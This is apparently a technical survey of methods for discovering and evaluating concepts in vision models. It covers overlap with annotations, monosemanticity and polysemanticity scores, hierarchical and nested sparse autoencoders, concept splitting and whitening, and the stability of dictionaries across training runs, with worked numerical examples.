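The classifier's output doesn't determine how finely to divide concepts, so researchers also compare concepts with human judgment. They check whether a concept covers the same pixels as an annotated object or part, whether the images that activate it look alike, and whether it helps people predict what the classifier will do. These checks can give conflicting results, partly because they treat narrow concepts differently.

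### Overlap with annotated objects and parts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) established the approach for comparisons with annotations. They scored how well single neurons line up with annotated objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours, and tested whether random mixtures of neurons match the annotations equally well. An extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concludes that single neurons are significantly more interpretable than one would expect from an arbitrary set of axes. This gives some support to defining a concept as a single neuron, which is the most restricted definition.

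Later work in this line measures the match by intersection over union, as Collins and colleagues did for the gymnast. The score depends on how finely people have divided the picture. If the head takes up two fifths of a dog, a concept that covers exactly the head scores 0.4 against the label "dog", and so does a concept that covers the whole dog against the label "head". We therefore can't tell from a low score whether a concept is finer than the label, coarser than it, or wrong.

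La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, describe neurons more flexibly, using formulas of up to three labels such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". An OR can combine fine labels into a coarse one, but no formula can produce "dog's head" if the annotations outline only whole dogs. They therefore replace the human annotations with a segmentation model that outlines whatever the user names.

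La Rosa and Gilpin compared the formulas from human annotations with those from a segmentation model on a scene classifier. For the strongest activations, the two sources shared only 56% of their labels. One neuron's label was "cdplayer" with human annotations and "videoplayer" with the model's, although both probably refer to the same kind of object. They estimate that differences in granularity affect 12% of the concepts. They could unify a third of these under a more general word. The rest were pairs that nearly always appeared together, such as "traffic light" and "road".

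La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate explanations of a bird species classifier from 1 to 5. One set of explanations used a fixed list with general labels such as "bird" and "animal", and the other used a list that included species and colours. The general labels scored higher for appearing in the highlighted regions (3.83 against 3.32) but much lower for relevance to the task (2.59 against 4.30). Participants rated the two sets almost equally for level of detail (3.22 against 3.27). La Rosa and Gilpin point out that non-experts find it hard to penalise a label like "bird", which is true of every picture.

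### Rediscovering labels that the method never saw

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tested whether discovery methods can find known categories without using their labels. They ran each method on ImageNet activations from the last layer of DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels. They then applied the concepts to ADE20K, an image dataset with a label for every pixel. For each of its 151 classes, they picked the single concept whose activation best predicted which patches belonged to the class.

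The table gives three of their measures. Purity is the share of a concept's 16 strongest patches that have the same label. Average precision measures how well the chosen concept detects its class. A class counts as covered if some concept reaches an average precision of 0.3 for it. SemiNMF is a variant of NMF that allows negative concept vectors. The last row combines nested training with a top-k rule.

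| Method | Purity | Mean average precision | Classes covered (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.795 | 0.031 | 4 |
| PCA | 0.612 | 0.093 | 12 |
| SemiNMF | 0.696 | 0.088 | 12 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.748 | 0.224 | 40 |
| Nested top-k autoencoder | 0.788 | 0.389 | 87 |

K-means has the highest purity in the table and the lowest coverage. It had 16,384 clusters, more than 100 per class, so a cluster could easily contain only one class and still miss most of that class.

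The coverage measure can count a class as missed because a method splits it among too many concepts. Suppose a class fills 1% of all patches and a method divides it evenly among several concepts, each of which fires only on that class. With three concepts, each has an average precision of about 0.34 and the class counts as covered, but with four, each has about 0.26 and the class counts as missed. This happens even though all four concepts have perfect purity and a person who looked at them together would find the whole class.

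K-means also had a mismatch that excessive splitting doesn't explain, since its best cluster for "person" was active on roads. The comparison between PCA and the autoencoder is uneven because PCA had at most 1,024 directions and the autoencoder had 16,384 latents, which gave the autoencoder more chances to match a class. But k-means had as many concepts as the autoencoder and covered far fewer classes, so having a large number of concepts isn't enough to cover many classes.

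Nested training alone raised the autoencoder's coverage from about 40 classes to 61, which fits the method's purpose of keeping general latents. The choice of network affects coverage at least as much. The nested top-k autoencoder covered only about 14 classes when Beattie and colleagues trained it on a network that had learned from images with captions.

They repeated the test on photographs of fish with ten annotated body parts. The nested top-k autoencoder covered seven of the ten. Parts that filled more patches had higher average precision, so this method, like those with far fewer concepts, is weaker on rare and small parts.

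The choice of labels can also change which layer looks best. Beattie and colleagues found that later layers matched ADE20K's labels better in all three sizes of DINOv3 they tried. They then looked for the small wing details that distinguish butterfly subspecies that mimic each other. When they ranked latents by how well they separated two subspecies, the third-to-last layer consistently did better than the last. A butterfly expert among the researchers examined the five highest-ranked latents for each of three pairs, and between 60% and 100% of them matched known diagnostic traits. An analyst who chose a layer using ADE20K's labels would have picked the last one, whose concepts were less useful for this task.

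### A correct label in the wrong place

A concept can also correctly predict whether a part is present without being about that part. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) studied concept bottleneck models. These classifiers score a list of concepts, then predict the category from those scores alone. In the supervised kind, people supply the concepts and label them in the training images.

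Most of these models detected annotated parts with more than 95% accuracy. Yet on PartImageNet, a dataset of animals, vehicles and bottles with outlined parts, only about 16% of a concept's heatmap fell inside the part it was named after. On Pascal-Part, which has smaller parts, the figure was about 5%. Since a dog's head and body usually appear together, a model can detect heads accurately by responding to the whole dog.

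Coarse heatmaps explain some of the shortfall. The models used ResNet50, and each cell in its final grid covers 2% of the image. The average annotated eye in Pascal-Part covers about 0.3%, so even a heatmap confined to one cell would be mostly outside the eye. A different way of drawing heatmaps raised the share inside the part to between 20% and 23% on PartImageNet, but the share stayed below 10% on Pascal-Part. The low percentages are therefore good evidence that accuracy doesn't show where a concept is located, but weaker evidence about how large the concepts are.

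### Do a concept's images look alike?

Discovered concepts often have no matching label, so many studies look only at the images that activate them. The intruder tests and the HU-MCD study did this with human participants. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) automated the comparison with a score for monosemanticity, which means having a single meaning.

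The score first rescales a latent's activations so that they run from 0 to 1. A separate network turns every image into a vector, and the cosine between two vectors measures how similar the images are. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, weighted by the latent's activations:

score = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

Here a_n and a_m are the latent's activations on images n and m, and s_nm is the similarity between the two images. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but only a weighted average fits the paper's description and the reported scores, which reach 1.00.

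Suppose we have two pictures of retrievers and two of poodles, where pictures of the same breed have a similarity of 0.8 and pictures of different breeds have 0.5. A "dog" latent with activation 1 on all four has two pairs at 0.8 and four at 0.5, so its score is 3.6/6 = 0.6. A "retriever" latent that fires only on the two retrievers scores 0.8, and so does a "poodle" latent. Splitting "dog" by breed raises the score by a third, even though "dog" is a coherent concept. A latent that fired only on two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1.

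Pach and colleagues found the same tendency in autoencoders trained on CLIP. One of these had five nested groups of latents, which they trained on photographs of plants, animals and other species. The average score rose from 0.06 in the most general group to 0.24 in the most specialised. The score also rose as they allowed fewer latents to be active at once:

| Latents active at once | Average score | Share of variation rebuilt |
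|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.07 | 75% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 61% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 31% |

The autoencoder that rebuilds the activations worst has the highest average. With only one latent active at a time, it would need a separate latent for dogs on lawns, like the "red triangle" latent described earlier. The pictures that activate such a latent would resemble each other more than pictures of dogs in general do.

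Widening the dictionary had a less regular effect. At CLIP's output, the best latent in a nested autoencoder scored 0.82 when the dictionary had as many latents as activations, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. The average score rose from 0.16 to 0.23 at four times the width, then fell to 0.13 at 64 times. A wider dictionary contains more latents with high scores but also many with low ones, so the average doesn't keep rising with width.

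The score measures how narrow a concept's meaning is, not how small an area it covers in the image. Because the score compares whole pictures, an "eye" latent that fires on cats, people and fish would score poorly even if its heatmap always covered exactly the eye, while a "golden retriever on a lawn" latent would score well despite covering most of the frame. The score is therefore a poor guide to whether a method has separated a dog's head from its body.

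To check the score against human perception, Pach and colleagues showed people 1,000 pairs of latents, each represented by its 16 strongest images. Participants chose the set that looked more similar and more focused on the same thing. The majority chose the latent with the higher score in 79% of pairs. That figure was 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and over 90% when they differed by more than 0.5. This is good evidence that the score tracks visible similarity, but it can't show that a higher score means a better level of detail, because people asked to pick the more similar set should also prefer images of retrievers to images of various dogs.

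The scores also depend on which network compares the pictures. The original neurons of CLIP averaged about 0.01 when the comparison used DINOv2 and 0.48 when it used a smaller version of CLIP. The autoencoders scored higher than the original neurons in both cases, but a score of 0.5 is far above the neurons' average with DINOv2 and barely above it with the smaller CLIP.

### What words hide

Average similarity can also be the same for a latent with two separate meanings and a latent with one varied meaning. Alshami and colleagues compared two direct measures of whether a latent has separate meanings. Both start from the 15 highest-scoring images for a concept and use a heatmap to find the relevant region in each.

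The first measure, Concept Polysemantic Entropy, uses a vision-language model to describe each region in a short phrase. Similar phrases are grouped together, and the measure is the entropy of the groups. It is low if one group dominates and approaches 1 if the images are spread evenly over many groups.

Alshami and colleagues introduced the second measure, the Visual Polysemanticity Score, which uses no words. It represents each region by a DINOv2 vector and divides the vectors into two to six clusters. A silhouette score then measures how clearly the clusters separate. If the best division scores above a threshold, the concept counts as having several visual meanings. A model's overall score is the share of its concepts that have several visual meanings.

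Suppose eight of the regions show car wheels from the side and seven show car bonnets from the front. If the language model labels them all "car", the entropy is low and the concept appears to have one meaning, but the visual vectors form two clear clusters. Conversely, the model might label regions that all show the same brown fur as "fur", "dog", "coat" and "brown animal", which raises the entropy although the pictures look alike. The language measure also needs a heatmap cutoff to cut out each region, so the result can depend on the cutoff chosen.

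The two measures gave conflicting results for five concept bottleneck models that discover their own concepts. Two of the models, CFM and MSAE, use nested sparse autoencoders. The language measure ranked them among the worst for mixing meanings, while the visual measure generally ranked them best. On everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, the visual measure at a low threshold detected several meanings in 33% of CFM's concepts and 39% of MSAE's, compared with 62% for DN-CBM, which uses an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

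Alshami and colleagues then asked 45 people to judge 60 concepts. Their judgments correlated at 0.51 with the visual measure and 0.18 with the language measure. This favours the visual measure, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The weaker correlation has the smaller p-value (0.002 against 0.023), which is impossible if both tests used the same number of observations. The paper also doesn't establish that the difference between the correlations is significant.

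The visual measure is fairer to broad concepts than average similarity is. "Dog" passes if the dogs in the pictures range gradually from one breed to another, because their vectors then form no separate clusters. But it may fail if the pictures show only retrievers and poodles, even though a person would call it one concept. Neither measure penalises needless splitting, because a "retriever" latent passes no matter how many near-copies of it the dictionary contains.

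*CBM-Bench* checks for such copies by scoring each latent as one minus the average positive cosine between its direction and those of all the other latents. Because the score uses an average, a few duplicates barely change it. In a dictionary of 6,144 latents, ten exact copies of a latent would lower its score by less than 0.002. All three autoencoder models scored high, but they could have done so even with a fair amount of splitting.

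### Do concepts help people predict the classifier?

A concept can look coherent and still be of little use. In the paper that introduced CRAFT, Fel and colleagues measured usefulness with an existing benchmark. Participants study images along with the classifier's predictions and an explanation of each, and try to work out the rules the classifier follows. They then predict its decisions on new images, over three sessions. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who trained without explanations, so a score of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

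The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, the classifier separates huskies from wolves and participants have to discover a bias. The second uses fossil and modern leaves, which untrained people find hard to tell apart. In the third, the classifier separates red foxes from kit foxes and participants have to understand complicated mistakes.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red or kit fox |
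|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best ordinary heatmap method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

For huskies and wolves, participants who saw CRAFT's full explanations correctly predicted the classifier's output 94% of the time, compared with 62% for those without explanations. For leaves, the figures were 86% and 75%, and the best ordinary heatmaps helped almost as much. For foxes, participants with CRAFT's explanations were right 52% of the time, which is close to chance and below the 60% for those without explanations.

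The results may differ because the tasks need different levels of detail. If a classifier relies on the background, one broad concept is enough to reveal the bias. Two kinds of fox share most of their parts, so concepts such as "fox's head" and "fur" would be active for both and wouldn't help participants choose. But ordinary heatmaps didn't help with the foxes either, and Fel and colleagues didn't compare coarse and fine versions of CRAFT on this benchmark. CRAFT also differs from ACE in its image regions and its factorisation, so its lead over ACE isn't evidence for a particular granularity.

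### Errors in opposite directions

Finer concepts score higher on average similarity. They also score higher on purity, but only until they are as fine as the labels. Coverage is highest for concepts as broad as the labels, so when the labels name whole objects, coarse concepts score higher than parts. Whether fine or coarse concepts are more useful depends on what the person has to predict.

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of dogs and cars, labelled only "dog" and "car", and half the dogs are retrievers. The similarities between dogs are the same as before. The average similarity is 0.6 between two cars and 0.1 between a dog and a car. The scores below are for four pictures of each kind.

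| Latent fires on | Monosemanticity score | Purity | Share of dogs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and cars | 0.31 | 50% | 100% |
| Dogs | 0.60 | 100% | 100% |
| Retrievers | 0.80 | 100% | 50% |

A latent that merges dogs with cars has low purity, and a latent that covers only one breed finds a small share of the dogs. Using both measures therefore reveals merging and splitting, whereas the monosemanticity score alone would rank "retrievers" first. To distinguish splitting from an incomplete concept, one can also combine several pure latents and check whether together they find all the dogs.

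Even this combination depends on how detailed the labels are. If the annotators had labelled breeds instead, "dogs" would have a purity of 50% for retrievers and would look like a merged concept. Labelling the same pictures at several levels, such as animal, breed and body part, would show whether a concept that fails at one level matches a label at another.

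## Can one method give coarse and fine concepts together?

If a dictionary contained both "bird" and "hen", and each was active wherever it applied, an analyst would not have to choose between them. CRAFT partly achieves this by dividing concepts it has already found. Several kinds of SAE are instead designed to learn general and specific latents in a single training run. Their main difficulty is keeping the general latents active once the specific ones exist.

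### Nested dictionaries

An ordinary SAE treats all its latents alike. A nested dictionary, also known as a Matryoshka SAE after the Russian dolls, puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the start of the list to work on its own. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, write the reconstruction loss as

Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

where x̂_m rebuilds the feature vector x from the first m latents only, and the sum runs over a few chosen values of m. By default, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* sets m to 1/16, 3/16 and 7/16 of the dictionary and then to all of it. The earliest latents contribute to every term, so training favours ones that help on many inputs.

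The earlier bird example shows how nesting discourages absorption. If the inner dictionary has room for one latent, the average error is 0.2 for a "bird" latent that fires on hens and 0.4 for one that ignores them. Nesting doesn't prevent hedging, though, because a latent that mixes bird and hen still has the lowest error.

### Nested sparsity levels

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, nest the number of active latents instead. For each input, they rank all the latents by activation and rebuild x several times, each time keeping more of the list:

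L = Σ_i α_i ‖x − x̂_i‖²

Here x̂_i uses the k_i most active latents, and k_i doubles from one level to the next, up to the full dictionary. The weights α_i are either all equal or largest for the smallest k_i. In a nested dictionary, the same latents form the inner group for every image, whereas with nested sparsity a latent can belong to the coarse description of one image and only to the fine description of another.

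The design doesn't directly reward general latents. If a level allowed only one active latent, it would favour the combined "hen" latent over "bird", because only "hen" can reconstruct a hen by itself. But levels that allow many active latents let both fire, whereas an ordinary top-k autoencoder always has a tight limit.

As evidence of a hierarchy, Zaigrajew and colleagues rebuilt CLIP's vectors from increasing numbers of latents, adding the most strongly activated first. Reconstructions from autoencoders trained with a single k of 32 or 64 stopped improving soon after that many latents, while those from the nested autoencoders kept improving. This is useful for reconstruction, but it is little evidence of a hierarchy of meaning, because the strongest latent on a picture may well represent a specific concept rather than a general one.

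### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit chooses latents one at a time. It finds the dictionary direction with the largest inner product with x, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains.

Suppose a hen has the vector (4, 1), and the dictionary contains "bird" (1, 0), "hen detail" (0, 1) and a combined "hen" latent (0.8, 0.6). The inner products are 4, 1 and 3.8, so an ordinary encoder that keeps two latents selects "bird" and the combined "hen", which largely repeat each other. Matching pursuit also selects "bird" first, but then subtracts its contribution, leaving (0, 1). The combined latent scores 0.6 on this remainder and "hen detail" scores 1, so the second step selects "hen detail" and completes the reconstruction.

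Each step therefore accounts for what the earlier steps left unexplained. This orders the concepts from large contributions to small ones, although a concept with a large contribution isn't necessarily a general one.

### Explicit parents and children

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the hierarchy into the autoencoder. Their idea is that "corgi" equals "dog" plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. The method processes each vector in four steps:

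1. A top-level SAE keeps the k most active parent latents.
2. For each active parent, a matrix maps x into a small subspace that belongs to that parent.
3. A small SAE in that subspace keeps a single child latent.
4. A second matrix maps the child's contribution back, and the method adds it to the parent's.

The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + 0.1 ‖x − x̂_parents‖² + λ₁ L_overlap + λ₂ L_sparsity

The second term trains the parents to reconstruct x on their own, much like the inner term of a nested dictionary. The third penalizes overlap between different parents, and the last keeps activations small. Because a child can't fire without its parent, a "bird" latent can't turn off when one of its children fires, but this design doesn't guarantee that the children are meaningful.

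Muchane and colleagues tested the design on a language model, where it reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE. One parent feature responded to marriage, and its child features responded to divorce, engagement and marriage itself.

### A test against the tree of species

Pach and colleagues tested nested dictionaries against the species tree of the iNaturalist photo collection. They trained their autoencoder on the photos with five nested groups, sized to follow the levels of the tree. For each latent, they took the 16 images that activated it most strongly and found the lowest branch of the tree shared by each pair. They then averaged the depths of those branches, where 1 means that two species share only a kingdom and 4 means that they share an order.

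| Group ends at latent | Intended level | Average depth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | kingdom | 3.33 |
| 16 | phylum | 2.92 |
| 69 | class | 3.85 |
| 359 | order | 3.86 |
| 1,536 | family | 4.06 |

Later groups tend to match deeper branches, and Pach and colleagues conclude that the dictionary's hierarchy can align with the human one. But the alignment is loose, since the averages would run from about 1 to 5 in an exact match, and the measured ones span little more than one level and don't rise steadily. The first average comes from only three latents, so it could easily be off by chance.

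Using the strongest images also makes general latents look narrower. A latent for all plants would score as deep as one for orchids if its 16 strongest images all showed orchids. The low groups may therefore be more general than they appear in the table.

### Groups of ImageNet categories

ImageNet's categories also form a tree, taken from the dictionary database WordNet. Olson, Hinck and colleagues used this tree to test ordinary SAEs, which have no nesting, in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They trained a separate SAE on the class token at each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned without labels.

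Each latent is matched to the smallest WordNet group that contains all the categories that activate it. Coverage is the share of that group's ImageNet categories that activate the latent. One latent at layer 24 fired on 7 of the 59 bird categories, so its coverage is 0.119. Height is the average number of steps up WordNet from the activating categories to the group.

By layer 36, 90 latents completely covered a group of two or more categories, such as whales, woodwind instruments, warships, or sharks and rays. An ordinary SAE can therefore learn some general latents that include all their specific cases. But these were less than 1% of the 12,288 latents, and complete coverage is easy for small groups such as whales, which contains only orcas and grey whales.

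Coverage can also be low for a latent that almost matches a group. If the whale latent also fired on one kind of fish, the smallest common group would expand to include many other animals, and coverage would fall sharply.

Olson and colleagues' results show that later layers align better with the hierarchy than early ones, although their discussion says the opposite. The class token held almost no information about the image in early layers, and more latents had high coverage in later ones.

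### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

These tests check whether latents match a known tree, but not whether a general latent stays active when a specific one is active. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with seven requirements, each with its own measure.

| Requirement | What they measure |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | how similar the images that activate a latent are (the monosemanticity score) |
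| Hierarchical abstractness | how often a child has a higher monosemanticity score than its parent |
| Sibling similarity | how similar the strongest images of a parent's children are |
| Activation implication | how often the parent fires when a child fires |
| Activation dominance | how often the parent is at least as strong as the child when both fire |
| Frequent refinement | how often at least one child fires when the parent fires |
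| Conditional correlation | whether the parent's activation rises with that of its strongest child |

The monosemanticity score tends to be higher for narrow latents, so it can measure how specific a latent is. When Grandien and colleagues applied it to ImageNet's hierarchy, the child category scored higher than its parent in 94% of pairs.

They compared six autoencoders with about 6,100 latents each: an ordinary top-k SAE, the four designs described above, and EWG-SAE, which applies different sparsity penalties to fixed groups of latents. They trained each type on vectors from three models. CLIP and DINOv2 supplied one vector per image, and Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that accepts images, supplied one per image patch.

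Only the explicit parent-and-child design comes with a ready-made hierarchy. For the others, the researchers built a graph after training, with a rule from Wittenmayer and colleagues:

C = (child's total activation on inputs where the parent also fires) / (child's total activation on all inputs)

They linked the two latents if C was at least 0.9, then removed very small groups, parents with hundreds of children, and links that merely skipped a level. This rule selects pairs that satisfy activation implication, so high scores for it in these graphs mean little.

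### Mostly two levels

The table shows the hierarchies for CLIP, averaged over three training runs. The top level counts as the first.

| Autoencoder | Latents in the hierarchy | Parents | Latents at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-k | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Nested dictionary | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| Explicit parents and children | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |
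| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most hierarchies had about two levels. Nested sparsity was the clear exception, with up to five or six. The pattern was similar for DINOv2 and Gemma-4, so Grandien and colleagues attribute the limits mainly to how the autoencoders learn and less to the model being analyzed.

Latents at the second level were clearly more specific than those at the first, but specificity hardly changed at deeper levels. About 1,700 of the latents from nested sparsity had a sibling that fired on mostly the same images, so some of the deeper levels may consist of near-copies, as in ordinary splitting.

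The ordinary SAE did well on abstractness and sibling similarity, so it had already learned sensible groups. It did poorly on activation because a parent often fired without any of its children. Nested sparsity improved activation considerably. The nested dictionary also improved activation, but its latents were mostly broad and the children were no more specific than expected by chance. EWG-SAE was no better than the ordinary SAE.

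The explicit design forces latents into a tree, which satisfies activation implication automatically but evidently doesn't give the tree any meaning. Almost none of the children were more specific than their parents, and many had no recognisable meaning. For example, one parent represented kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either.

Matching pursuit's latents may have structure even though their graph is empty, because the graph depends on latents firing together. Once the method has subtracted "bird", little remains for another bird-like latent to capture, so the two rarely fire together. The researchers also linked latents using a different similarity measure. This produced a graph, but children were more specific than their parents in only 3% of pairs.

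### When a strong child weakens its parent

In the usual form of absorption, the general latent does not fire. Grandien and colleagues found a milder form, which they call soft absorption, even when both the general and the specific latent fired. In every type of autoencoder with a graph, a substantial number of parent latents fired more weakly as their children fired more strongly, although the average correlation was positive.

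Partial absorption in the bird example produces this pattern. Suppose a hen's vector has a bird part of strength 1 and a hen part of strength h, and the hen latent carries some of the bird direction. If the bird latent has the encoder row w₁ − 0.5w₂, its activation is 1 − 0.5h.

| Strength of the hen part, h | "Bird" activation | "Hen" activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
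| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.68 |

The two latents rebuild every vector perfectly, but the clearest hens have the weakest "bird" activation, so an analyst who ranked images by "bird" would find those hens near the bottom.

A child concept can reasonably be stronger than its parent in some pictures. In a picture of an egg, for example, a model may be more certain of the egg than of the chicken. Grandien and colleagues therefore expect parents to be stronger only on average. They suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with consistent activations could be more useful than a sparser one without them.

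### "Birds" and "pool"

In the hierarchies that nested sparsity finds in CLIP, "birds" includes various kinds of bird, among them chickens, which divide further into roosters, hens and eggs. "Birds" also includes angels, probably because of their wings and feathers. Roosters and hens are kinds of chicken, but eggs are something chickens produce, and angels only look similar to birds.

The "pool" group contains swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These have little in common visually, but CLIP learned from captions, and English uses the same word for swimming pools and the game of pool. The group therefore reflects something CLIP learned. It would be surprising in a classifier trained only on category labels, with no text to connect a billiard table to a swimming pool.

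None of the three models evaluated is the kind of image classifier that most concept discovery methods study. Training on category labels may group features differently, especially in the last layer. The graphs also depend on the rule used to build them, though the autoencoders ranked much the same when the researchers changed the 0.9 threshold.

### Dividing concepts that people have already labelled

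Two methods from 2026 fix the coarse level with human labels and discover only the finer one. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, start from a concept embedding model. This is a relative of the concept bottleneck model that represents each labelled concept by a whole vector instead of a single score. Their method, Concept Splitting, divides a concept such as "contains vegetables" as follows:

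1. Collect the concept's vectors from the training images.
2. Separate the images where the model predicts vegetables from those where it doesn't.
3. Train an SAE on each set.
4. Treat each latent as a possible sub-concept, such as "contains onions", and label the images that activate it.

A hierarchical version of the model is then trained on the old and new labels. This model estimates the probability of "vegetables" partly from the most likely sub-concept, so a confident prediction of "onions" raises the probability of "vegetables" and can't replace that prediction. If a person corrects the model by marking onions as present, the model marks vegetables as present too.

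Hill and colleagues compared the sub-concepts with labels they had held back. On five datasets, the average ROC-AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same architecture without sub-concept labels scored between 0.73 and 0.88. But they counted only sub-concepts that matched a held-back label with a score above 0.7, so the averages don't show how many of the discovered sub-concepts were meaningless.

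Twenty people judged whether the names of sub-concepts found on ImageNet were examples of their parents. Their answers were favourable 67.9% of the time, against 4.0% for random words. The 67.9% includes 7.3% in which they said the two names meant the same thing, which would make the sub-concept no finer than its parent. People agreed that a picture showed the named sub-concept in 54.8% of cases, against 0.9% for random pictures. Random words and pictures are easy to beat, so the study shows that the sub-concepts are related to their parents but not that they divide them well.

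Barton, Le and colleagues, in *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, work directly with image classifiers, including ResNet50 and VGG-16. They replace one normalisation layer with one that removes correlations between activations, then rotates the axes so that each represents a concept. People set the coarse groups in advance, such as "nape colour", and give each group some labelled axes and at least one free axis. The rotation maximises

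Σ_j mean(q_j · z) + λ Σ_S mean(max_{j in S} q_j · z)

where z is an image's vector after the correlations are gone and the q_j are perpendicular axes. The first sum aligns each labelled axis with its own examples. The second uses images that have only a coarse label, and aligns each with whichever axis in group S already responds most.

In one test, black, green, red and white napes had their own labels, while blue napes appeared only in the coarse group. The free axis came to respond to blue napes. This is a single example, but it shows that a method can find a division within a known concept that is missing from the labels.

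On the larger set of bird concepts, the method ranked images of a concept higher on that concept's axis than ordinary concept whitening did, which has no groups (ROC-AUC of 0.82 against 0.67 at one layer). Adding the layer usually lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, and never by more than five. But the method retrains the classifier, so its groups don't show how the original network divided the same features.

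### A kind of dog and a part of a dog

A retriever is a kind of dog and a dog's head is part of one, so the two concepts are finer than "dog" in different senses. The iNaturalist and ImageNet trees contain only kinds. Concept Splitting subdivides a concept's presence in the whole picture and doesn't locate the concept. Concept whitening for birds has coarse groups for parts such as the beak, tail and throat, but people named those parts and cropped the training images to them, so the method only had to find kinds of beak or tail. Success in these tests therefore doesn't show that a method can separate heads from bodies or wheels from windows.

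Wittenmayer and colleagues deliberately mix kinds and parts in their hierarchies. Under "turtle", they would accept both "leatherback turtle" and "turtle shell". They apply the linking rule to image patches because in whole images it could make "field" the parent of "cow" just because cows often stand in fields. It would also make a dog and its head each other's parent, since they appear in nearly the same images.

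Patches avoid this, but many parts still don't fit the rule. Bicycles and buses also have wheels, for example. If only 70% of a wheel latent's activation falls on cars, its link to "car" fails the 0.9 threshold, even though every car has wheels. A "car wheel" latent can pass, but the more general "wheel" latent drops out of the hierarchy.

The parts that remain can get exactly the same scores as kinds. Suppose 40% of the dogs are retrievers, and the head takes up 40% of every dog. "Retriever" and "dog's head" then each fire on 40% of dog patches and never without "dog", so they have the same scores for activation implication and frequent refinement. The difference shows only within individual pictures, where "retriever" covers the whole dog or none of it, while "dog's head" covers the same fraction of every dog.

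## Is there one correct set of concepts to find?

If a classifier has one correct set of concepts, a good method should find the same set on a second run, on slightly different images or with a larger dictionary. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often don't, at least in language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random initialization. The runs shared only 30% of their latents. In a blog post from EleutherAI, the group behind that paper, two runs shared about 53%, and the overlap fell as the dictionary grew. Many of the unmatched latents were still interpretable, so a concept that makes sense to a person may well be missing from the next run.

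### Two pairs of concepts with the same fit

Suppose one activation responds to a car's wheels and another to its paintwork. The grid cells are coarse, so every position in the sample contains some of both. The feature vectors are (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). Here are two pairs of concepts that rebuild these vectors exactly.

| Feature vector | Coefficients for "wheel" (1, 0) and "paintwork" (0, 1) | Coefficients for "mostly wheel" (3, 1) and "mostly paintwork" (1, 3) |
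|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| (2, 2) | 2 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (1, 3) | 1 and 3 | 0 and 1 |

Neither pair needs a negative number, so NMF can return either one, or something in between such as (5, 1) and (1, 5), depending on its starting values. In general, if UW rebuilds the activations, so does (UR)(R⁻¹W) for any invertible matrix R. A method's restrictions rule out most choices of R, but often not all.

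More varied images can make the answer unique. If the sample also contains a pure wheel position (3, 0) and a pure paintwork position (0, 3), only the pure pair fits without negative numbers. Removing a few close-ups could therefore make the answer ambiguous again, which is one way a small change in the dataset can change the concepts.

A sparsity penalty also breaks the tie, but it favours the mixed pair. If each direction has length one, rebuilding the three vectors takes a total activation of 12 with the pure pair and about 9.5 with the mixed pair.

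### Matching two dictionaries

The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so comparing two runs means pairing up their directions first. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, define stability as

stability = the largest value, over all one-to-one pairings, of (1/n) Σ_i cos(d_i, d′_i)

where d_i and d′_i are paired directions from two dictionaries with n directions each. A standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all.

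A score of 1 means that the two runs found the same directions, but runs that score slightly below 1 can still differ meaningfully. For example, the pure and mixed pairs in the car example have a stability of 0.95. Chance agreement is above zero because each direction has many possible partners. With 2,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest partner typically has a cosine of about 0.12.

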